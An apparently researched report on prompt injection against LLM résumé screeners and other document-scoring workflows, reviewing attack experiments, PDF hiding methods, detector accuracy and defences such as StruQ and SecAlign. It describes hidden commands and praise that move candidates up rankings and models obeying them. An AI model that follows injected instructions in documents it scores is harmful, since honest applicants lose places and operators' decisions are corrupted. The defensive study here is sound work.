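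In *Judicial Prompt Injection*, the law firm ECIJA discusses an attempt to manipulate AI in legal proceedings and calls it an early warning. This evidence on courts comes from a single case rather than an experiment, so it shows that someone has tried such an attack but not how often such attacks succeed.

None of these experiments measures attacks on loan applications, insurance claims or court filings. The success rates from hiring and peer review are a poor guide to those attacks, because a lender may check an applicant's income against bank records and a judge hears from an opponent who has a strong incentive to look for tricks. An organisation in these fields would need to test its own workflow.

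## Who is harmed when decisions can be manipulated

When the number of places is fixed, a manipulator who gets one takes it from someone else. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 interviews and ten of them, or 1%, successfully manipulate the model. Roughly the same share of real résumés contain hidden text. If none of the ten would otherwise have made the list, they take a fifth of the interviews, and the applicants who would have ranked 41st to 50th lose theirs. Those applicants receive the same rejection as the others who weren't selected and will probably never learn what happened.

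When an exam has a fixed pass mark, a student's false pass harms whoever later relies on the certificate, but it doesn't cause another student to fail.

### One manipulator among ten applicants

The experiments by Baxi and colleagues show displacement most directly, because the models ranked applicants against each other. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked pools of ten candidates for an IT support job that required at least five years of experience. In some pools, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years, while in others all ten had five years. The models ranked each pool with and without an added sentence in one résumé, either the sentence of praise or a command to rank that candidate first. Each test ran for 100 rounds, with the résumés in random order.

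| Manipulator | Model | Places gained, praise | Places gained, command | Rank improved, praise (%) | Rank improved, command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 59.7 |
| Stronger, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 59.2 | 79.0 |
| Stronger, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 49.0 |
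| Weaker, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 41.0 | 93.2 |
| Weaker, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 45.6 |

The average starting place among ten equal candidates is 5.5, so a manipulator can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, manipulators gained more than four, which put them at or near the top. Baxi and colleagues did not track what happened to the other nine candidates, but each place a manipulator gains in a ranking moves another candidate down.

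Some of the jumps were much larger than the averages. Praise improved the weaker candidates' rank in 41% of DeepSeek's rounds and gained them 3.0 places on average, so the rises must have averaged at least 7.4 places. Praise usually didn't improve a weaker candidate's rank, but when it did, it moved them from near the bottom of the list to near the top. The same calculation casts doubt on one of GPT-4o mini's results. Among equal candidates, praise improved rank in 7.4% of rounds and gained 0.6 places on average. That implies rises of more than eight places out of a possible nine, so nearly every résumé that rose must have started last or second to last.

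According to the paper's text, stronger candidates succeeded more often with DeepSeek, but its table shows this only for praise. With the command, stronger candidates succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for weaker candidates. This is probably because one of the five stronger candidates is normally in first place already and can't rise, which limits the group's success rate to about 80%. If so, the command worked nearly every time a candidate could rise, in both groups.

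With DeepSeek and the command, the five weaker candidates rose by an average of 6.5 places. Their average starting rank can't have been lower than eighth, so they ended at an average of 1.5 or better, ahead of people with twice their experience. The paper understates this result when it says weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones.

These results come from one job and synthetic résumés that differed mainly in years of experience. Real résumés give a model more information, which Baxi and colleagues say could make manipulation either more or less effective.

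### When many applicants manipulate

Baxi and colleagues also let several candidates manipulate the decision at once, over 30 rounds. When DeepSeek evaluated pools of equal candidates, the gain from adding the sentence shrank as more candidates added it, and almost vanished when about 80% of them did.

Suppose k of n equally qualified applicants manipulate the LLM that ranks them, and it places every manipulator above every honest applicant. On average, each manipulator gains (n − k)/2 places and each honest applicant loses k/2. With ten applicants, the average gain per manipulator is 4.5 places if one manipulates, one place if eight do, and zero if all ten do.

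Manipulation looks self-limiting here because the experiment compares each result with a pool in which nobody manipulated. But an applicant who expects others to manipulate must either join them or rank below them. The next table applies the simple model to ten equal applicants and three interviews.

| Number who manipulate | Manipulator's chance of an interview | Honest applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|
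| 0 | – | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 38% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | – |

Manipulation helps an applicant most when few others do it. Once three applicants manipulate the model, honest applicants are certain to be rejected, so they have a strong reason to join in even though the benefit shrinks as more people do. If everyone manipulates it, each applicant has the same 30% chance as at the start, but anyone who stops alone will be rejected, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Manipulation doesn't always work on real models, so the pressure to join in would be weaker than in the table. It is also still rare, so most applicant pools are close to the table's top rows.

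If every applicant tried to manipulate the model, the ranking would probably also become less accurate, because some would write more effective text than others and the ranking would partly reward that skill. If they all added the same sentence, it would no longer distinguish anyone, and the model could go back to comparing qualifications. Baxi and colleagues did not test how differences in skill affect the ranking. In their mixed pools, they let either the stronger or the weaker candidates manipulate, but not both. The gains faded in each case, though the command helped the weaker group more when only a few of them used it.

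### Why a higher cut-off doesn't solve the problem

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave this kind of problem a mathematical form. A "Jury" publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. A "Contestant" with true features x can then present different features y at a cost c(x, y). The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, while the Contestant wants to be accepted without paying too much. Someone whom the rule would reject therefore changes x to y if

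f(y) = 1 and c(x, y) < 2,

where 2 is the difference between acceptance and rejection.

In one example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it uses the number of books to choose students, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. A school that expects families to buy up to 50 extra books could raise its requirement by 50. But a family that honestly met the old requirement but not the new one would then have to buy books too, or their child would lose the place.

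Even this imperfect remedy depends on books costing money. If every change costs less than 2, any rule that accepts one document will accept everybody, because everyone will find it worthwhile to imitate that document. Adding a hidden sentence to a résumé takes almost no effort, and the only real deterrent is the risk of getting caught. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by moving the cut-off, and needs either evidence that is hard to fake or a real chance of catching manipulation.

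Keeping the rule secret may help for a while, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They also proved that calculating the best rule is computationally intractable for general costs under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to rules that are only locally best, meaning no small change improves them.

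Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, adapted the theory to applicants who use LLMs to rewrite their résumés. This is not prompt injection, and many applicants do it openly. The paper's mathematical model treats rewriting as free because it costs so little, but applicants differ in which LLM they can use. Cohen and colleagues prove that if one group's LLM reliably produces better résumés, a member of that group is at least as likely to be accepted as someone with an identical original résumé and a worse LLM. In their tests for one product manager job, the best LLMs raised unqualified applicants' résumés to the same scores as qualified applicants' original résumés.

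They propose that the employer score each résumé both as submitted and after rewriting it with a good LLM, then count the higher score. They tested this on 520 real résumés, using a program that scores résumés by comparing their words with the job description. Half the applicants had GPT-4o and half had no LLM. For a design job, the share of qualified applicants accepted rose from 22% to 38%, and the gap between the groups fell from 27 percentage points to 1. For a project manager job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5.

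The scheme reduces the advantage of polished writing but offers little protection against prompt injection. The employer keeps the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten résumés, so if hidden text has already earned the original a high score, the rewrite can't lower it.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study how an employer should hire when some applicants are much better at manipulation than others. The employer can see credentials and work history, but must infer other qualities from material such as cover letters. Applicants can present a quality r above their true quality x, at a cost that depends on (r − x)/θ, where θ is their skill at manipulation. As the differences in θ grow, a strong cover letter becomes weaker evidence of x. Qian and Yu prove that, if applicants' costs count as well as the quality of the people hired, the best hiring rule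 then approaches one that uses only credentials and work history.

Manipulation can harm people who never compete with a manipulator directly. An applicant with unusual ability but an ordinary work history can show that ability only through a cover letter or take-home task, and loses that chance when employers stop trusting such material. Some evidence suggests this has begun. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined 5 million cover letters on an online job platform, and Qian and Yu describe it as one of two recent studies suggesting that AI assistance makes cover letters less informative.

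Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong credentials directly and offering some of the others an optional route based on the material they submit. This also avoids the kind of wasted effort seen in one of their examples, where applicants spend nearly as much on manipulation as the job is worth to them, yet the employer hires the same people it would have chosen from credentials alone.

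The argument depends on skill at manipulation being unrelated to ability among people with similar credentials. Qian and Yu cite studies in which AI assistance helped weaker applicants most, so the two may be related. The employer must also be able to trust the credentials. Having a model read them from an applicant's own PDF does not verify them, so an employer who relies on them more heavily would have to check them.

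### When many employers use the same model

Employers often buy screening software from the same few suppliers, a situation that researchers call algorithmic monoculture. This can concentrate false alarms on a small group of honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 honest people each send the same résumé to 20 employers, whose detectors wrongly flag 2% of honest documents. This produces about 4,000 false flags. If the employers use unrelated detectors, about 3,300 people get at least one flag, but practically nobody gets 20. If all the employers use the same detector, all 20 flag the same 200 people.

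Those 200 people may not know why. For example, an applicant could use a résumé template without knowing it contains hidden text, which would trigger the shared detector at every employer.

Suppose hidden text in a job application has a 10% chance of fooling any given model. If 20 employers use unrelated models, the text has an 88% chance of working at least once. If they all use the same model, and it always gives the same answer, the text has a 10% chance of working at all 20 and otherwise fails everywhere. The danger of a shared model is that after one success, the applicant can expect the text to work at the other 19 employers, and so can anyone they share it with. Different job descriptions and prompts would make this less reliable.

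*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined real decisions by one supplier, pymetrics, on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The supplier's software scored people on online games, so this is evidence about shared models rather than about LLMs or hidden text. Forty-two models served more than one company, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score. Of those who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Of those who applied for ten, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of a rejection recommendation, the average in the data, those figures would have been about 3% and almost zero.

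In a simulation based on these models, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment that sent fictional applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections were consistent with independent decisions. They suggest that the higher risk of being rejected everywhere may be a distinctive feature of relying on one supplier. The comparison can't establish this, because the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters would also agree about some of them.

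The harm may also fall unevenly. For 10.6% of the positions researchers could assess, the hiring software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful racial group, a gap that can prompt scrutiny under US employment rules. This gap did not show in the figures for all positions combined. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) similarly argues that biases shared between LLMs shut some groups out of jobs more often than others.

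Using different LLMs may provide less variety than employers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. The paper also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each employer chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. If all the employers used the same LLM, the figure would be 75%, since they would all interview the same people.

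These are ordinary errors, and none of these studies measures how often one manipulation works across many employers. Using different models would probably give employers only partial protection, since in Mu and colleagues' tests a false notice that requirements had been relaxed raised the rating at least 33% of the time with every model.

Some philosophers and economists think the worry about monoculture is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the objection to monoculture as the claim that the people it excludes could reasonably reject it if an alternative with few drawbacks would exclude fewer people. The paper looks at who ends up with a job, and argues that even extreme monoculture may be fairly benign. Kim and colleagues give some support to this view. They simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs and found that when all the employers used the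 same LLM, people who could send many applications had less of an advantage. Successful applicants also got employers they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose, but this result leaves out applicants who didn't find a job.

The defence works better for false passes than for false flags. Someone who fools a shared model may get interviews with all 20 employers but can accept only one job, so the other 19 can hire someone else. If the shared detector wrongly flags an honest applicant, that applicant loses all 20 chances.

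## Checking documents before the model reads them

A checker can find hidden text by comparing the page a person sees with the text that software extracts, without knowing what the hidden text says or which model it targets. If E is the set of words that software extracts and V is the set of words visible on the page, the suspicious words are

H = E − V,

meaning those in E but not in V. A hidden command and a hidden list of skills both end up in H, even if nobody has seen the wording before.

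The checker should compare small areas of a page at a time. If an applicant hides the word "Python" on a page that also shows it in visible text, a whole-page comparison will miss the hidden copy.

### Ways of hiding text in a file

The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026) shows that anyone with an ordinary PDF editor can hide text by turning it white, shrinking it to one point or putting it behind an image. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) and *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025) describe several other methods.

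| Method | What a person sees | What software may extract |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is transparent or matches the background | Nothing | The hidden text |
| Text at or near size zero | Nothing, or a thin line | The hidden text |
| Text behind an image | The image | The hidden text |
| Text outside the edges of the page | Nothing | The hidden text |
| Text on a layer that is switched off | Nothing | The hidden text |
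| A font that draws the wrong shape for each letter | Normal text | Different text |
| Letters stored in a different order from the one on the page | Normal text | Different text |
| Replacement text meant for screen readers | Normal text | Different text |

A search for white or tiny text would miss the last three methods, because the print on the page looks normal. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six platforms. Most of the systems that extracted the stored text got the wrong words, but systems that used optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page, were robust.

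Extraction programs also differ in which text they keep. Murray found that pdftotext, a common one, ignores text on switched-off layers and beyond the outer page boundary, but that ChatGPT could still read both. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* finds that several PDF parsers keep some invisible text. A checker therefore needs the same extracted text as the model, or it may approve a document with hidden text that only the model receives.

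A check for invisible text needs the original file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that many systems convert a PDF to plain text before any security check. This discards the colours, positions and font sizes that would have shown which words were invisible.

### How the two hireEZ detectors work

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for their study of hireEZ résumés, and hireEZ now uses both in its products. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) applies four rules to each piece of text in the PDF and picks out any that meets at least one of them:

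1. The font is smaller than about 4 points.
2. The text colour is very close to the background colour.
3. The area where the text should appear is almost uniform, with a standard deviation in pixel intensity below 3.0.
4. Less than 1.5% of the pixels in that area differ from the background, so the text leaves almost no ink on the page.

For the colour rule, HCD treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 and measures the distance

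d = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²].

The color distance between text and page is 0 for white text on a white page and about 442 for black text on the same page. HCD flags text with a distance below 15.

An LLM then classifies each piece of text that HCD picked out as either an attempt to manipulate screening or a harmless accident. If it classifies any piece as manipulation, HCD flags the résumé. Only about 2% of résumés reach the LLM, and it reads only the suspicious pieces, which keeps the cost low. But applicants write those pieces, so they could include hidden commands meant to manipulate the checking LLM too.

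The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) checks for hidden text without using rules about fonts or colours. It converts each page to an image and gives a vision-language model all the images and the extracted text. The model looks for text that is in the extraction but not in the images, then judges whether someone hid it on purpose.

VDA could catch some text that HCD's rules are likely to miss. Text behind a detailed photograph may pass the rules because the area is full of visible ink, and text in an altered font passes because it looks normal. VDA compares the words themselves, so it should catch both tricks if the model reads the page carefully. With long documents, the model often fails to do this, and it sometimes reports that visible text is missing.

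### How accurate the flags are

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the candidate-matching résumés, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Both produced a result for 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés. The rest were left out mainly because VDA timed out, usually on very long documents, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the detectors handle these.

Both detectors flagged the same 517 résumés, HCD alone flagged 276, and VDA alone flagged 85. The researchers then checked samples by hand and counted a résumé as manipulated if the flagged text was where the detector had located it, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

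| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

HCD's precision can be calculated from the first two rows. If all 517 shared flags and 60% of HCD's 276 other flags were correct, about 683 of the 793 résumés it flagged were manipulated, or 86.1%. Under the same assumption about the shared flags, 558 (517 + 41) of the 602 résumés VDA flagged were manipulated, or 92.7%.

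HCD's false alarms included decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. VDA's false alarms often came from the model misclassifying visible text as hidden. Because their causes differ, the two detectors' false alarms are less likely to coincide, which helps explain why agreement between the detectors is such strong evidence.

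HCD takes 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per résumé, while VDA takes 24.8 seconds and costs $0.0134. For 10,000 résumés, that is about $1 and $134. An employer can use the detectors separately or combine them, and the validation gives a rough idea of the results:

| Rule for flagging | Flagged | Manipulated | Honest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCD flags it | 793 | 683 | 110 | 86% |
| VDA flags it | 602 | 558 | 44 | 93% |
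| Either flags it | 878 | 724 | 154 | 82% |
| Both flag it | 517 | 517 | 0 in a sample of 100 | near 100% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a résumé would miss about 207 manipulated résumés that at least one detector found, but would spare about 154 honest applicants a false flag. VDA would also need to check only the 793 résumés that HCD had already flagged, which would cost about $11, compared with $831 for all 62,029.

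The reviewers' decisions about intent are less certain than the percentages suggest, because hidden keywords left over from a template look just like keywords hidden on purpose. Precision here measures how often the hidden text was real and looked intentional, not how often the applicant meant to cheat.

### How many cases the detectors miss

Recall is much harder to measure because someone has to search for manipulation in documents that no detector flagged. Finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés sets only a loose limit on how many cases the detectors missed.

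Let q be the share of unflagged résumés that contain hidden text. A random sample of n résumés then contains none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The sample therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 3%, or about 1,800 missed résumés. For small q, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A larger sample would narrow the range considerably if it also contained no hidden text:

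| Unflagged résumés checked, none with hidden text | Upper bound on the share missed | Upper bound on the number missed | HCD's recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1,800 | 27% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 610 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 180 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 60 | 87% |

The last column is HCD's 683 correct flags divided by the possible total of manipulated résumés, which is the 724 that either detector found plus the number in the third column. Even if the two detectors together missed none, HCD's recall would be 94%, because VDA found 41 manipulated résumés that HCD did not.

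The overlap between the detectors gives a more optimistic estimate of how many manipulated résumés both missed. HCD caught 517 of the 558 that VDA found, or about 93%. If it also caught 93% of those VDA missed, about 13 escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the detectors miss cases independently, but both look for invisible text and depend on GPT-5's judgement. A résumé that gets past one is therefore more likely than average to get past the other.

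Other evidence doesn't settle the question. With 1,800 missed cases, about 4% of the résumés would contain hidden text instead of 1.2%. Greenhouse's estimate of 1% is closer to the lower figure, but its detection method may miss similar cases, and ManpowerGroup's looser estimate is consistent with both. To find out how much its own detector misses, an employer will have to check far more than 100 unflagged files.

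### Why wording alone is a poor signal

General-purpose detectors check the extracted text for signs of an injection. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks an LLM whether someone has tampered with the text. DataSentinel uses an LLM trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions, and flags the text if that LLM reacts to it. PromptGuard had much the same weakness as PromptArmor in Zhang and colleagues' test on 10,000 résumés.

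| Detector | Manipulated résumés caught, out of 100 | Precision | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% | 0.79 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% | 0.03 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% | 1.14 |

DataSentinel did worse than chance. Flagging résumés at random would give a precision of about 1%, the share of résumés that were manipulated. DataSentinel's precision was lower, so it was more likely to flag an honest résumé than a manipulated one.

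The low recall of the other two has a simpler explanation. Once software has extracted the text, a hidden line that lists Python and SQL is identical to a visible one. A detector that receives only the extracted text can't tell them apart, so if it flags the hidden list, it will also flag every honest applicant who lists the same skills.

Only 9.5% of the manipulated résumés in this dataset contained commands. If the 100 test cases had the same mix, a detector that recognised every command and nothing else would have caught nine or ten of them. PromptArmor and PromptGuard may therefore have done fairly well at detecting commands, as their developers intended, but this approach misses most manipulated résumés.

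The test can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are, because the researchers used those detectors to choose the examples. Both detectors had flagged all 100 manipulated résumés and passed all 9,900 honest ones. Any résumé with hidden text that both had missed would be labeled honest, and if a general detector flagged it, that would count as a false alarm.

Checking a document's extracted text may not be enough to detect manipulation, even when the hidden text contains instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. On a test set of 2,919, PromptGuard caught 25% of the manipulated files. Their own detector, which used the PDF's structure as well as its text, caught 971 of 973. Its results were uneven, however, on hiding methods left out of its training. When the hidden message was spelled out by letters spread through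 the text, the detector rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than its clean counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, checks both wording and visibility. It first searches for passages similar to ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then converts the area around each match to an image, runs OCR on it, and reports any suspicious words that OCR can't find. PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents Murray had collected, but he had found many of them by searching the web for similar phrases. A hidden list of skills would probably match none of the ten phrases, so it would never reach the OCR step.

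### False alarms when manipulation is rare

If 1% of documents are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is wrong about just over half of the documents it flags. Out of 10,000 documents, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, a precision of 48%.

Rearranging the formula for precision gives the highest false-alarm rate a that an organisation can accept if it wants precision p:

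a = rb(1 − p) / (p(1 − b)),

where r is recall and b is the base rate. For 90% precision with the same recall and base rate, a must be about 0.1%, or one honest document in a thousand. HCD comes fairly close, since about 110 false flags among some 61,300 honest résumés is a rate of 0.18%.

Few published tests can confirm a rate this low. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 honest files, or 4%. Its precision was 93% in their test, where a third of the files were manipulated, but would be about 20% if only 1% were. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, reports no false alarms for another résumé checker, but that test included only 32 clean documents, all synthetic. By the same reasoning as for missed cases, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

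The evidence for PhantomLint is better. Murray ran it on all 3,257 available papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference. It flagged three (0.09%), all of them false alarms. ICML's organisers had earlier found hidden prompts in accepted papers. Their authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

Two of the false alarms came from OCR errors near non-English letters, and the third came from a passage deliberately set in very small type. PhantomLint could catch hidden lists of skills if it ran OCR on every passage instead of only the suspicious ones, but OCR errors would then cause more false alarms. Scans, which already averaged 68 seconds per paper, would also take longer.

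### Rejecting the document

An organisation can keep hidden text away from the model by rejecting any document that contains it, but this would also reject many legitimate files. Scanning software often adds a transparent layer of text over the image of a page so that people can search it. Authors add descriptions of images for blind readers, and PDFs routinely carry metadata such as a title and keywords.

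If a system automatically rejects flagged documents, an honest person loses a job or university place with each false positive. In the example with 10,000 documents, this would happen to 99 people, including some who had made their documents accessible. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to a human reviewer instead, with the evidence attached. What the reviewer should do next depends on fairness and law as well as detection.

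### Removing the hidden text

The organisation can instead remove hidden text from the copy that the model reads and keep the original file for human readers. A false alarm then usually removes only a watermark fragment or an image description from the model's copy of an honest application, so the organisation can use a more sensitive detector than it could if each flag meant rejection.

As OneOffTech notes, the text layer on a scanned document is itself transparent, so a program that deletes all transparent text could leave a scanned transcript blank. Comparing the words in the layer with those in the scan avoids most of this problem, because the two match except where the scanning software misread a word, and only the misread words would be deleted.

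Wermelinger describes another program, which renders the page and removes any content that has no visible effect. It handles white and covered text, but it shouldn't be the only check. A sentence can look normal on the page but have different replacement text for screen readers. Deleting that sentence would change the page, so the program would keep both the sentence and its replacement text.

No font size cleanly separates hidden text from legitimate small text. Removing text below 4 points leaves 5-point text that most readers will overlook, while a higher limit starts to remove footnotes. Removal can also be incomplete. Murray says PhantomLint may identify only part of a hidden prompt, which is enough to raise an alarm but could leave the rest for the model to read.

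### Reading only an image of the page

The third option is to ignore the stored text, convert each page to an image, and either run OCR on the image or give it to a vision-language model. This deals with altered fonts, rearranged letters, replacement text and most invisible text. Luo and colleagues recommend it for uses where security matters.

Converting a document to an image doesn't block all hidden text, because software can read print that people can't. Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read text only one shade darker than a white background, so he had to blur low-contrast areas before running it. Very faint text also misled some of the vision-language models in the study of cancer images.

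OCR can misread unusual names, small print and crowded layouts, which affects honest applicants too. The errors near non-English letters in Murray's test suggest that some groups would be affected more than others. Converting pages to images also removes image descriptions and working links, such as one to a portfolio. In Wermelinger's comparison of countermeasures, rendering followed by OCR is the slowest and takes the most effort.

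*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that sounds similar but works differently. It turns text that software has already extracted into an image before the model reads it. The image includes any hidden text, printed in black on white. The idea is that models are less likely to obey a command in an image because developers train them to follow instructions mainly in text.

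The defence reduced the success of attacks that tried to make a model use a tool. In one set of tests with fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When attackers could adapt, attacks on GPT-5.4 mini still succeeded 17.8% of the time. Further training on harmless instructions in images weakened the effect, so it may not last in future models.

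In a scoring workflow, a command that changes the answer is a greater risk than one that makes the model use a tool. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about documents that contained a command to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. When the documents were images, five of the models almost never followed the command. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed it 78% of the time, compared with 99% when the documents were text. It followed the command more often when the font was larger, so images that are easier to read may also be less safe.

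Images also made Qwen worse at its real task. On questions that required two pieces of evidence from a document, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text. Four of the other models stayed within about 3% of their text scores, and GPT-5 nano fell to 89% of its own. Assessing a résumé often means combining evidence, such as adding up years of experience across several jobs, so an employer would need to check its own model for this drop.

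Neither study tested data injection. A hidden list of skills is no less convincing when printed as an image, because the model only has to read it as part of the résumé.

### Text that anyone can see

Barach argues that checking for concealment puts manipulators in a dilemma, because hiding their text exposes them and leaving it visible means a human reader may notice it. In the *ResumeShield* test, the checker caught 68 of 72 manipulated documents, and the four it missed all contained reworded commands in visible text. The test used synthetic web-page résumés and hiding methods that the checker was built to find, so the argument is more useful than the detection rate.

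The dilemma depends on someone reading the page. If software rejects most applicants before a recruiter opens their files, a visible command may carry little risk for the applicant. Even a careful recruiter may see nothing wrong with the kind of self-praise Baxi and colleagues tested. Such a sentence, like a false claim to a degree, is the same on the page and in the extracted text. It therefore leaves H empty and reaches the model whether the organisation rejects documents with hidden text, removes that text or reads only images of the pages.

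## Limiting what a document can change

Even after every check on the file, the model still reads visible text written by someone with a stake in the result. An organisation can instruct the model to treat that text as untrusted, choose a model trained to ignore commands in it, or design the workflow so that the text affects less of the decision.

### Marking the document and warning the model

The easiest protection is a change to the prompt. A developer can mark the document as data, which researchers call spotlighting, or add a reminder about which instructions to follow.

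*AutoDojo* (2026) tested both methods on agents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in one of its simulated settings, a workplace chat. Some attacks had fixed wording, and the benchmark generated the others.

| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, reminder | Generated, no defence | Generated, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 1.0 | 15.2 | 5.7 |
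| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 71.4 | 50.5 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9 | 10.5 | 26.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The reminder cut the success rate of fixed attacks by three-quarters on DeepSeek but by less than a fifth on Gemini. It cut the success rate of generated attacks on DeepSeek by only about half. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-5.4 mini to 2.9%, but on Gemini the rate rose slightly to 89.5%. The effects of warnings were just as uneven in the grading tests.

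Mu and colleagues tested a harsher warning on résumé screeners, a single sentence telling the model to label any candidate who tries to cheat as no match. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the warning cut the success rate of hidden commands from 82.6% to 8.4%, but invented jobs still succeeded 85.9% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the same warning cut the success rate of invented jobs from 40.0% to 1.3%. An employer therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

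A warning works only if the model can tell which sentences don't belong. That is hard when a false notice about relaxed requirements reads like part of the job description. Even with the warning, such notices succeeded against GPT-5 three-quarters of the time. The word "cheat" is also vague, so a model might apply it to an honest applicant who praises their own work.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

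Developers can instead train the model to treat the document differently from the prompt. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, use a résumé scorer as one of their examples. Their method has two parts:

1. A program outside the model accepts the developer's prompt and the applicant's data separately. It joins them with a reserved separator and filters out anything in the data that could pass for the separator.
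2. The researchers train the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. In the second group, the correct answer ignores the extra instruction.

This defense reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%, with little or no loss of quality on ordinary tasks. Automated attacks did better. On a Llama model, attacks that another LLM repeatedly rewrote succeeded 97% of the time without the defense and 9% with it. The strongest attack, which used the model's internal calculations to choose its characters, still succeeded 58% of the time.

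Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to what the training rewards. Let x be an input that contains an injection, y₁ the answer to the developer's instruction, and y₂ the answer to the injected one. StruQ trains the model to minimise

−log p(y₁ | x),

which makes the right answer more likely. In a classifier with two possible labels, making one label more likely makes the other less likely. An LLM can give a vast number of answers, so the right one can become more likely while the injected one stays as likely as before.

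SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the first, with a method called direct preference optimisation. The quantity to minimise becomes

−log σ(β [log(p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)) − log(p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x))]).

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The model now improves by making y₁ more likely or y₂ less likely.

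Training used only two simple kinds of attack, but no hand-written attack succeeded against the resulting models. Computer-optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, even though the attackers had full access to the model, which applicants rarely have.

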